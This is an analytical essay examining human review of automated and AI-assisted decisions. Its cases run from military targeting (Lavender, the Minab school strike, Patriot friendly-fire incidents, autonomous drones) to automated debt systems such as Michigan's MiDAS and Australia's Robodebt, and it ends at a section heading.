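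The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. No outside body appears to have examined the program, so the account remains an allegation by several people who say they used it.

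If the officers' account is accurate, the 90% figure was a poor reason to stop checking. With 37,000 names, one error in ten means about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The sample was large enough, because if it contained 300 names, the true figure was probably between 86% and 93%. But the same intelligence service supplied the answers used to check the sample, and affiliation with an organisation is a looser test than being a fighter whom an army may lawfully attack.

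The 20-second check would also have caught few of the errors. According to the officers, the program sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Most of these people could easily be men, and checking a target's sex would catch only the women. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. More time would have helped little unless the officer also opened the intelligence file.

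### The school in Minab

In Minab, people failed to catch an error that was probably human. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, according to the Associated Press (2026). The death toll is uncertain. A July letter from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and 24 colleagues (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites reports that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

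The building once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards' naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found that it had separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. These findings are the firmest evidence because anyone with the same images can check them.

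The findings about responsibility are preliminary and reached the public through leaks. Reuters first reported in March that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). People briefed on the inquiry said that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used coordinates based on outdated data (WRTV, *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*). An investigating officer reportedly submitted a report in April, but in July a defence official still called the investigation ongoing. In mid-October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections.

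The more specific claims come from unnamed sources. According to press reports that the senators repeat, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a tool not connected to the database used for choosing targets. Others later reviewed the site several times, and nobody updated the database. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on some targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

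There is no public evidence that an AI system chose the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said that the base was probably on a target list people had compiled over decades and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Maven still had a large part in the war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that it combined radar, satellite and drone data into one picture of the battlefield and suggested which unit should strike which target and how. Critics blame over-reliance on AI for civilian deaths in the campaign. Faster planning may have left reviewers with more targets and less time for each, which would make AI an indirect cause, but nobody has shown that this happened with Minab.

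Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a web search or a closer look at satellite images would have revealed the school. That is true of software instructed to make those checks, but a program that read only the targeting database would also have mistaken the school for a naval base.

Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Reviewers who saw only the current photograph and the old label had little reason to ask. Adding reviewers can therefore achieve little. Three people who each miss one error in five will together miss fewer than one in 100 if they work from different evidence, but if all three rely on the same outdated record, the third will catch almost nothing that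 the first missed.

If the reports about 2019 are right, an analyst caught the error more than six years before the strike, but the organisation lost the correction. The warnings reportedly gave commanders a second chance to catch it. A warning is a weak safeguard if a commander in a hurry can dismiss it. Software could instead block a target until someone has recorded a recent check. This would be the military equivalent of Lonkar's pass-or-fail gates, and it would not require AI.

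On 16 September 2026, five witnesses discussed military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of members of the US House of Representatives. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony was expert opinion about where military AI is heading and does not establish what happened in Minab.

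Central Command has reportedly responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. This seems sensible, because public maps are independent of the military's own records. Software that identifies objects in images is less dependable. Maven's success rate was below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. The current version is probably better, but reviewers who expect it to flag schools may stop looking for them.

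### Designing review that adds information

Reviewers need time and permission to get new evidence, for example by phoning the hotel or asking for this week's satellite image.

How disagreements between the person and the software are resolved also matters. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study gave way because their last step was to reconsider their own answer. To avoid this, a company can record the clerk's first answer and send every disagreement to a second clerk, who does not know which answer came from the software. A military force can require the person and the software to identify a target separately and hold fire unless they agree. This second rule will let some real targets escape, and a ship with a missile approaching may not be able to take that risk.

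A company can measure its reviewers by slipping known errors into their work. Airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto scans of real bags. The wholesaler could plant 100 wrong matches over a few months and count how many the clerks catch. At $5 a check this costs $500, and if they catch 80, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Seeing errors more often should also help clerks stay alert. If a clerk approves a planted error, the wholesaler must remove it before it reaches the accounts. Armed forces can't safely plant false targets in live operations, so they have to do it in exercises, where people may be more careful than at the end of a long night.

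In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use bad software. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. The official then gets the blame for errors that nobody could have expected them to catch, while the agency and the software's maker get less of the blame.

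The experiments largely support Green's first claim, but they do not show that people can never review software well. On the LSAT questions, people reviewing the same AI scored between 47% and 72.5%, depending on what they saw. His second claim is harder to test because it concerns what agencies would have done without the requirement, but the Lavender allegations fit it closely. Even if each approval took 20 seconds, an army could truthfully state that a person had approved every target.

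Green wants an agency to show that its software is suitable, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and put both to public scrutiny before it uses the software. Supporters of better-designed review could accept most of this, since planting errors and measuring how many reviewers catch would provide the evidence he wants. They would still disagree about what to do while that evidence is missing. A company can keep its clerks for three months while it measures how many errors they catch, and if they catch few, it has wasted some money. Public scrutiny is much harder for armed forces, which keep their error rates and procedures secret. A force that cannot show that its reviewers catch mistakes should have to justify its targeting software as if nobody were reviewing the targets.

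## Weapons that engage targets without approval of each one

Some weapons already engage targets without a person approving each one. American warships have carried automatic guns that can do this since 1980, and Russia has probably used attack drones with this ability in Ukraine since 2025. People still set such limits in advance as what kind of object the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. They may or may not be able to stop it once it is active.

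| Weapon | Who sets the target class | Who sets the area and time | What a person can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Designers and crew: fast objects closing on the ship | The crew switches it on; the gun's short range sets the area | The gun, at any time |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Programmers: objects that fly like missiles | Commanders place the battery and choose the mode | The launch, if the crew acts in time, and the missile in flight |
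| Harpy | Its users: types of radar signal | The launch crew picks the area; fuel limits the time | Little or nothing after launch |
| Molniya | The operator picks one object | The operator | The attack, until the radio link fails |
| V2U without a modem | Whoever trains and loads the software | The launch crew, within the limits of its battery | Nothing after launch |

### Automatic defence against missiles

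Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that is a warship's last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself, then judge whether the target has been destroyed, which is nearly the whole kill chain. But the gun covers only a small area around the ship, and at 4,500 rounds a minute it would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds.

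The current version can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones. Speed distinguishes an incoming missile from almost everything else at sea, but automatic fire would be much harder to justify against small boats and helicopters, which fishermen and rescue crews also use.

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft at longer ranges. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a radar detects and identifies an object, a computerised control station manages the launch, and the interceptor flies towards a predicted meeting point, tracking the target with its own radar as it gets close.

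*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on Army air defence to describe the Patriot system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley mainly criticises automatic mode for being close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence what the software does.

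Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and people would tolerate a lot of risk in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because people could not control such fast and complex intercepts step by step. Hawley says the Army then trusted the mode too much, ignored reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and cut the crews' training and experience. He warned about this in a 1992 paper.

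### Drones that finish an attack or choose a target

Harpy is an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that could find and destroy enemy radars. According to Just Security, this arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it picks up a suitable radar signal and then dives at the source. Radar signals are easy to recognise, so it needed little computing power. But its receiver cannot detect whether the radar is in an empty field or next to a clinic, and an enemy can hide a radar from Harpy by switching it off.

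Many newer drones can finish an attack after losing their radio link. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how this works in Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks onto a target, and software then follows it in the camera image and corrects the drone's path, even if jamming cuts the link.

The Molniya's software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without identifying whether it is a tank or a bus. The Pentagon would class the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target. But if a child runs up to the vehicle after the link fails, the operator cannot call off the attack. The software might also lose the vehicle behind a building and pick up a different one on the other side.

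Ukraine's defence intelligence agency described the key feature of Russia's V2U drone as the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Hubina (2025), *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. The drone carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive over 40 to 60 kilometres. It navigates by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the terrain, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. The same article also describes a manual mode, in which an operator steers the drone over a Ukrainian mobile network.

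The best evidence that the V2U drone attacks without human control comes from recovered drones. CSIS reports that those recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have steered or recalled them. The later drones did carry a computer that could run image-recognition software for vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

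That evidence doesn't show which targets the Russians told the drones to attack. The V2U could be set to attack any vehicle it finds or only a certain type within a small area. CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This may be right, but witnesses who saw the drones circle may not have known the planned route. The incident also came before the versions without modems, so an operator could have been involved. Most of the technical information comes from Ukraine, which has good access to the wreckage and an interest in what people conclude from it.

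### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Such errors can happen when automatic classification, a crew's trust in the system and missing information combine.

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent a signal requesting identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

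The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the causes. Programmers had based Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile on the many types in use worldwide, rather than on those Iraq might have, so it was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircrew did not know that the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Nobody had loaded the unencrypted identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.

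The crew followed the rules for self-defence. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In the British account of this case, the crew launched the missile, though the case is sometimes described as a machine killing people by itself. The crew's approval did not help because they had almost no information beyond what the software displayed.

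After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, but this arrangement failed ten days later.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his ship. One Patriot battery reported a missile, and the command centre accepted the track. A second battery then reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

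Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, the officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley also says that there was no missile and that radar interference had produced a false track. When the interceptor arrived, it used its own radar to search for a missile and found White's aircraft instead.

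If Hawley is right, no one intended to fire, and the safeguard caused the launch. Hawley also says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but a military spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How accurate the Patriots were

The same batteries did very well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight definite successes and one probable success, and none of the nine did any damage. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, crews held fire on another six missiles because of where the system predicted they would land.

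Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so if each sortie counts as one case, the Patriots correctly left friendly aircraft alone 99.995% of the time. This figure is rough, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. Enemy missiles were so rare, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one, that even a tiny error rate made a large share of the engagements wrong.

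The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls:

- The encrypted identification system worked very badly. Training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- The different air defence systems did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war there were nine engagements in 30 days.

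It recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, repairs to the identification system, and more control by operators.

Operator control is only useful if operators can tell when the system is wrong. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, worried about the crews' lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation", and asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the 2003 shootings, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The Army later added such incidents to its training and taught crews to question the display. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

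People also shoot down friendly aircraft with little help from software. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If so, a pilot made the same mistake three times in one morning, in crowded airspace. To judge Patriot fairly, we would need the error rate of human crews in the same conditions, which nobody seems to have measured.

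### Why the open sea and sky are easier

Radar can provide most of the information a ship's defences need. An object flying low and straight towards a warship at several hundred metres a second is very likely a weapon with nobody aboard. Few other objects are nearby, and the crew can often warn ships and aircraft to stay away.

Targets in the sky are harder to identify when they could be aircraft. The study *Meaning-less Human Control* includes three airliners that air defences shot down: an Iranian one in 1988, a Malaysian one in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020. Crews decided to fire in all three cases, and 764 people died. These cases show that a target can be unclear even in open sky, though they don't show that software would have done worse.

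A camera may be able to find every person in a city street without showing whom a soldier is allowed to attack. A man with a rifle might be a fighter, a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his door. A fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, though he may look much the same from above. Better image recognition would help to tell a rifle from a shovel, but whether someone is a lawful target also depends on what they intend and whom they work for. The street also contains many more civilians than fighters, so the base-rate problem that affected the Patriots would be severe.

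Attacks on military equipment fall between these cases. A tank is easier to recognise than a fighter in ordinary clothes, and civilians rarely drive one. But a tank has people inside, and others may be sheltering beside it.

### The case from speed

An incoming missile can leave too little time for anyone to approve a shot. In January 2024, a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). At 900 kilometres an hour, a missile covers that distance in just over seven seconds. In that time, a sailor would have to notice the alert, understand it and respond, and the gun would have to fire. The argument for automatic fire is very strong in such cases. The crew can judge earlier whether the situation is dangerous enough to switch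 the gun on.

It was weaker for the Tornado. A minute is enough time to press a button or, if the radio works, to ask another battery's crew a question.

In attacks on people, the attacking force usually decides when to begin, and a drone can often wait. If it waits too long, the force usually loses a target rather than a crew. Sometimes the delay is more dangerous. A mortar team may fire at soldiers, drive off two minutes later, and kill people the next day. But two minutes is long enough for an operator to look at a video. If only a few seconds remain, an automatic defence can shoot at the mortar shell, which does not require software to decide who is a fighter.

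A more worrying version of the argument is that an enemy who removes approval of each target will act faster overall. That could be true, and it gives each side a reason to remove approval because it expects the other to, but the added speed would not make targeting more accurate.

### The case from jamming

If the rules require a live link for every drone attack, an enemy can stop the attacks by blocking the radio. Jamming is therefore a reason to automate drones, but not Phalanx, whose crew is on the same ship as the gun.

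Software can solve much of this problem without choosing targets. It can navigate by terrain, keep a drone steady, and finish an attack on an object that an operator has already selected. Some drones stay in contact with the operator through a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, although CSIS notes that the cable adds weight and reduces payload and endurance.

The decision is hardest when jamming begins before the operator has seen any target. The force then has to bring the drone back, let it crash, or let it choose a target itself. If the drone is hunting radars or tanks in an area that civilians have left, letting it choose has a military benefit and a moderate risk. If it is hunting people in a town, losing the link makes its decision worse, because nobody can add information or call off the attack. Jamming gives a force a reason to want such a weapon, but it doesn't make people on the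 ground easier to identify.

### The case from numbers

A mass missile attack can overwhelm a crew. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and each approval takes 30 seconds, the defenders need ten people who do nothing else. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation, and he warns that crews who interfere too much could also fail. But in 2003 the Patriots faced about two missiles a week. A better design would let crews use automatic mode during a mass attack and return to approving each shot when the attack ends.

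Attacking forces also want to use more drones than they have pilots for. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with some 400 of its more expensive Lancets. In Ukraine, three to six people often work with one small drone, which is a serious constraint at that scale.

However, software could replace most of those people even if a person still approved each target. Suppose software flies 100 drones an hour to their search areas, and each finds one possible target. If an operator needs five minutes to examine each target, nine operators are enough. A force that can afford 100 drones an hour can probably afford nine operators. An attacker can also launch fewer drones so that operators can keep up, whereas a ship's crew cannot choose how many missiles to face.

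### One error in many places

Copies of the same software can repeat a mistake in many places before anyone understands it. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The software's timekeeping became less accurate the longer the system ran, and after about 100 hours the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Every battery with that software had the same fault. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the failure to illustrate its wider argument that accidents are more likely when developers hear from military operators only at the final tests, too late to change the design.

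A drone keeps the same fault until someone changes its software. Human crews also repeat mistakes, especially when they share the same training, but an operator who hears about a bad strike can be more careful an hour later.

Suppose a force launches 2,200 drones a month, a faulty update makes one in 50 attack the wrong kind of object, and nobody connects the reports for two weeks. By then the drones will have made about 20 wrong attacks. Noticing the fault could take much longer with a drone like the later V2U, which has no modem and so sends back no pictures. Unless another aircraft is watching, the people who launched it may never learn what it hit.

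Agreement between systems can also hide an error. The second Patriot's report in the F/A-18 case seemed to confirm the first, but it came from the same type of radar, with similar software and a similarly trained crew.

### When automatic systems react to each other

Two systems can also trigger responses from each other. In a third incident in 2003, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot attacked the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the battery looked like an enemy missile site.

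A pilot took part in that exchange, but software could produce the same sequence. Two rival navies might send armed drones into the same strait, where one drone's radar locks onto the other as a precaution. The second drone's software classifies the lock as the start of an attack and fires at the radar. The first navy's ships detect a real missile and fire back at its source. Each system has followed its rules, and the navies could be fighting before either government knows anything has happened.

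There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of two opposing autonomous systems starting a battle, so the likelihood is hard to judge. Automatic defence might make a crisis safer if captains who trust it feel less pressure to shoot first. The danger depends largely on what the weapon may shoot at. A gun that only destroys missiles close to its own ship gives the other side little to retaliate for. A system that automatically attacks the launcher is far more dangerous, and requiring a person to approve that attack would give people time to talk first.

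### What armed forces are fielding in 2026

The drones now in wide use mostly automate parts of an attack. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of Molniya has basic AI functions. The Ukrainian article *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) describes growing use of AI-guided drones and discusses whether decoys can fool them. The Ukrainian outlet УНН reports in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that such drones generally still needed an operator to identify targets. The V2U seems to be an exception, but it may not remain one for long. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield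 incentives will end human targeting entirely.

The United States is reorganising its forces around unmanned weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star commander and connect the people who use drones more closely with those who build them. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command.

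*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the deadlines for the new command in an internal memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

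The command's name can mislead because its mission covers unmanned systems in general, including remotely controlled ones. The published parts of the memo concern buying, staffing and organising these systems, and do not settle which may attack without approval.

It is not publicly known whether the United States already has an offensive weapon that engages targets without approval of each one. Just Security reads Pentagon policy as not currently authorising any, and knows of no reports to the contrary, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said it deploys none. One could come from projects in development such as Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

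Claims about other countries are often as hard to check. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, which the manufacturer disputes. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* repeats a Ukrainian officer's claim that a new version of Russia's Shahed drone picks the most valuable target by itself. The Nvidia computer found in the wreckage could make that possible, but it doesn't prove the claim because it could also run navigation software. Investigators would need the drone's software and mission orders to check the claim, and even those would not show how often the drone had picked the wrong target.

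## Moral objections to automated credit and debt decisions

Order-to-cash software can treat people unjustly, even though it doesn't kill anyone. A wrong entry in the wholesaler's accounts harms nobody until someone acts on it, for example by refusing the hotel credit, stopping a delivery or demanding money. If the software credits the hotel's $17,640 to another hotel and a clerk corrects the entry that evening, neither customer needs to know.

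### Refusing credit, stopping a delivery and demanding money

The wholesaler has no duty to lend, so a mistaken refusal of credit denies the hotel a benefit but not something it had a right to. Stopping a delivery is more serious, because the wholesaler has already accepted the order and the hotel may have guests arriving on Saturday. Demanding money that the hotel doesn't owe is usually the hardest to defend, because the wholesaler is claiming a right to someone else's money and the hotel must either pay or spend time proving the claim wrong.

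The size of a business customer matters too, because errors between firms can hurt individual people. A hotel chain has an accounts department to deal with a mistaken payment reminder, but the owner of a six-room guesthouse may do the accounts herself at night and may have pledged her home as security for the business's debts.

Errors are also harder to define in credit decisions. Whether a hotel owes money is a matter of fact, but a credit check predicts whether the hotel will pay. Suppose 100 hotels each have a 20% chance of not paying, and the software estimates this perfectly. If the wholesaler refuses all of them, it turns away about 80 that would have paid. A better model could distinguish more of the good payers from the bad ones, but no model will do so perfectly.

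### Michigan's MiDAS

The best evidence of what happens when software bills people for debts without human review comes from two governments. Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent benefit claims. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and the agency used it to decide cases dating back to 2007.

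Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in that period. The state reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%.

MiDAS was wrong in 93% of its accusations. If it had also correctly cleared a million honest claims, its overall accuracy would have been about 98%.

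The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which its staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Nearly half of the reviewed accusations were wrong even with staff involved, but the gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't measure how much the staff helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages.

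About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). They waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Australia's Robodebt

Averaging was also the central fault in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the ruling that approved the latest settlement, describes how the scheme worked. Software took each person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported earning each fortnight. Anyone whose figures differed had to explain why. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the government decided that they owed it money.

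Suppose a waiter earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) The waiter reports every fortnight's income correctly. The tax office has a yearly total of A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

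| | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay | Benefit received | Benefit due on averaged pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | Not relevant |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$150 |

The waiter owes nothing, but averaging makes it look as if the waiter was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. A 10% penalty would bring it to A$6,435.

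The data and arithmetic in this example are correct, but the rule is wrong because it works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that experts had long known that many people on benefits don't have such stable earnings.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

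A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces many of the commission's findings. A pilot had shown that about 60% of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging. The commission knew of several people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

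The government cancelled the debts, promised to refund the money, and in November 2020 settled a class action for a further A$112 million. The Federal Court of Australia judge who approved the settlement in June 2021 said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they knew the scheme was unlawful (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). The royal commission then uncovered thousands of new documents, and the claimants sought more compensation.

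In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the first. This includes A$475 million for compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that helped fund the case. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Robodebt was the main part of a package that ministers had expected to save A$1.7 billion.

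### What carries over to a company

MiDAS and Robodebt checked welfare payments, whereas order-to-cash systems collect payment for sales. The Australian government could take money from people's tax refunds and bank accounts, while the wholesaler normally has to ask for payment and, if refused, sue. Someone out of work also cannot switch to another welfare agency the way a hotel can switch to another chair supplier. The two systems' error rates do not carry over to order-to-cash processing either, because a wholesaler that sent wrong demands to most of its customers would soon lose them.

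In both cases, software compared two records and treated a mismatch as a debt, and the government then collected from people who had never explained the mismatch. The wholesaler's software could follow much the same steps. It could apply the hotel's payment to the beds, find the chairs unpaid, send two reminders, and stop the next delivery when nobody answers.

### Knowing the reason and being able to answer it

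To contest a decision, a person has to know about it, learn the reason for it, and reach someone who can change it. Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the state's unemployment agency did not properly notify people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who had a part-time job while on benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, but she had to report her pay weekly, so she reported half of each payment. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures didn't match, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end. If a clerk had told her the reason at the start, they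 could probably have settled the matter in one phone call.

Anyone who claims that someone owes them money should be able to say why. A wholesaler can usually explain to a hotel in one sentence how it matched a payment: "We received $17,640 and applied it to your invoice for beds." The hotel can then reply that the money was for chairs. A credit refusal is harder to explain when it is based on a model that weighs hundreds of facts. Clerks who refuse credit don't always give reasons either, and data-protection law mainly protects individuals, not companies. But the wholesaler could still list the facts that counted most against the hotel and let it correct any that are wrong.

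### Who has to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, government officers examined the file and could ask employers for records when deciding that someone owed money. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove debts that often dated back as far as five years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that people had to find old payslips and bank statements that the department had the power to demand.

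It is reasonable to ask people about a discrepancy, since they generally know their own work history better than a government department does. But it was unjust to treat a missing or incomplete answer as proof of a debt. Someone may fail to reply because the letter went to an old address, they are ill, or the employer has closed. The pilot suggested that the government would rely on averaging in most cases, so this fallback mattered more than the request for information.

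The burden of proof should depend on who has the records. The wholesaler has the bank statement and the delivery records, so it should check both before it insists that the hotel owes money. The hotel can more easily show that four chairs arrived broken, so the wholesaler can fairly ask it for a photograph.

### Whom the errors hit

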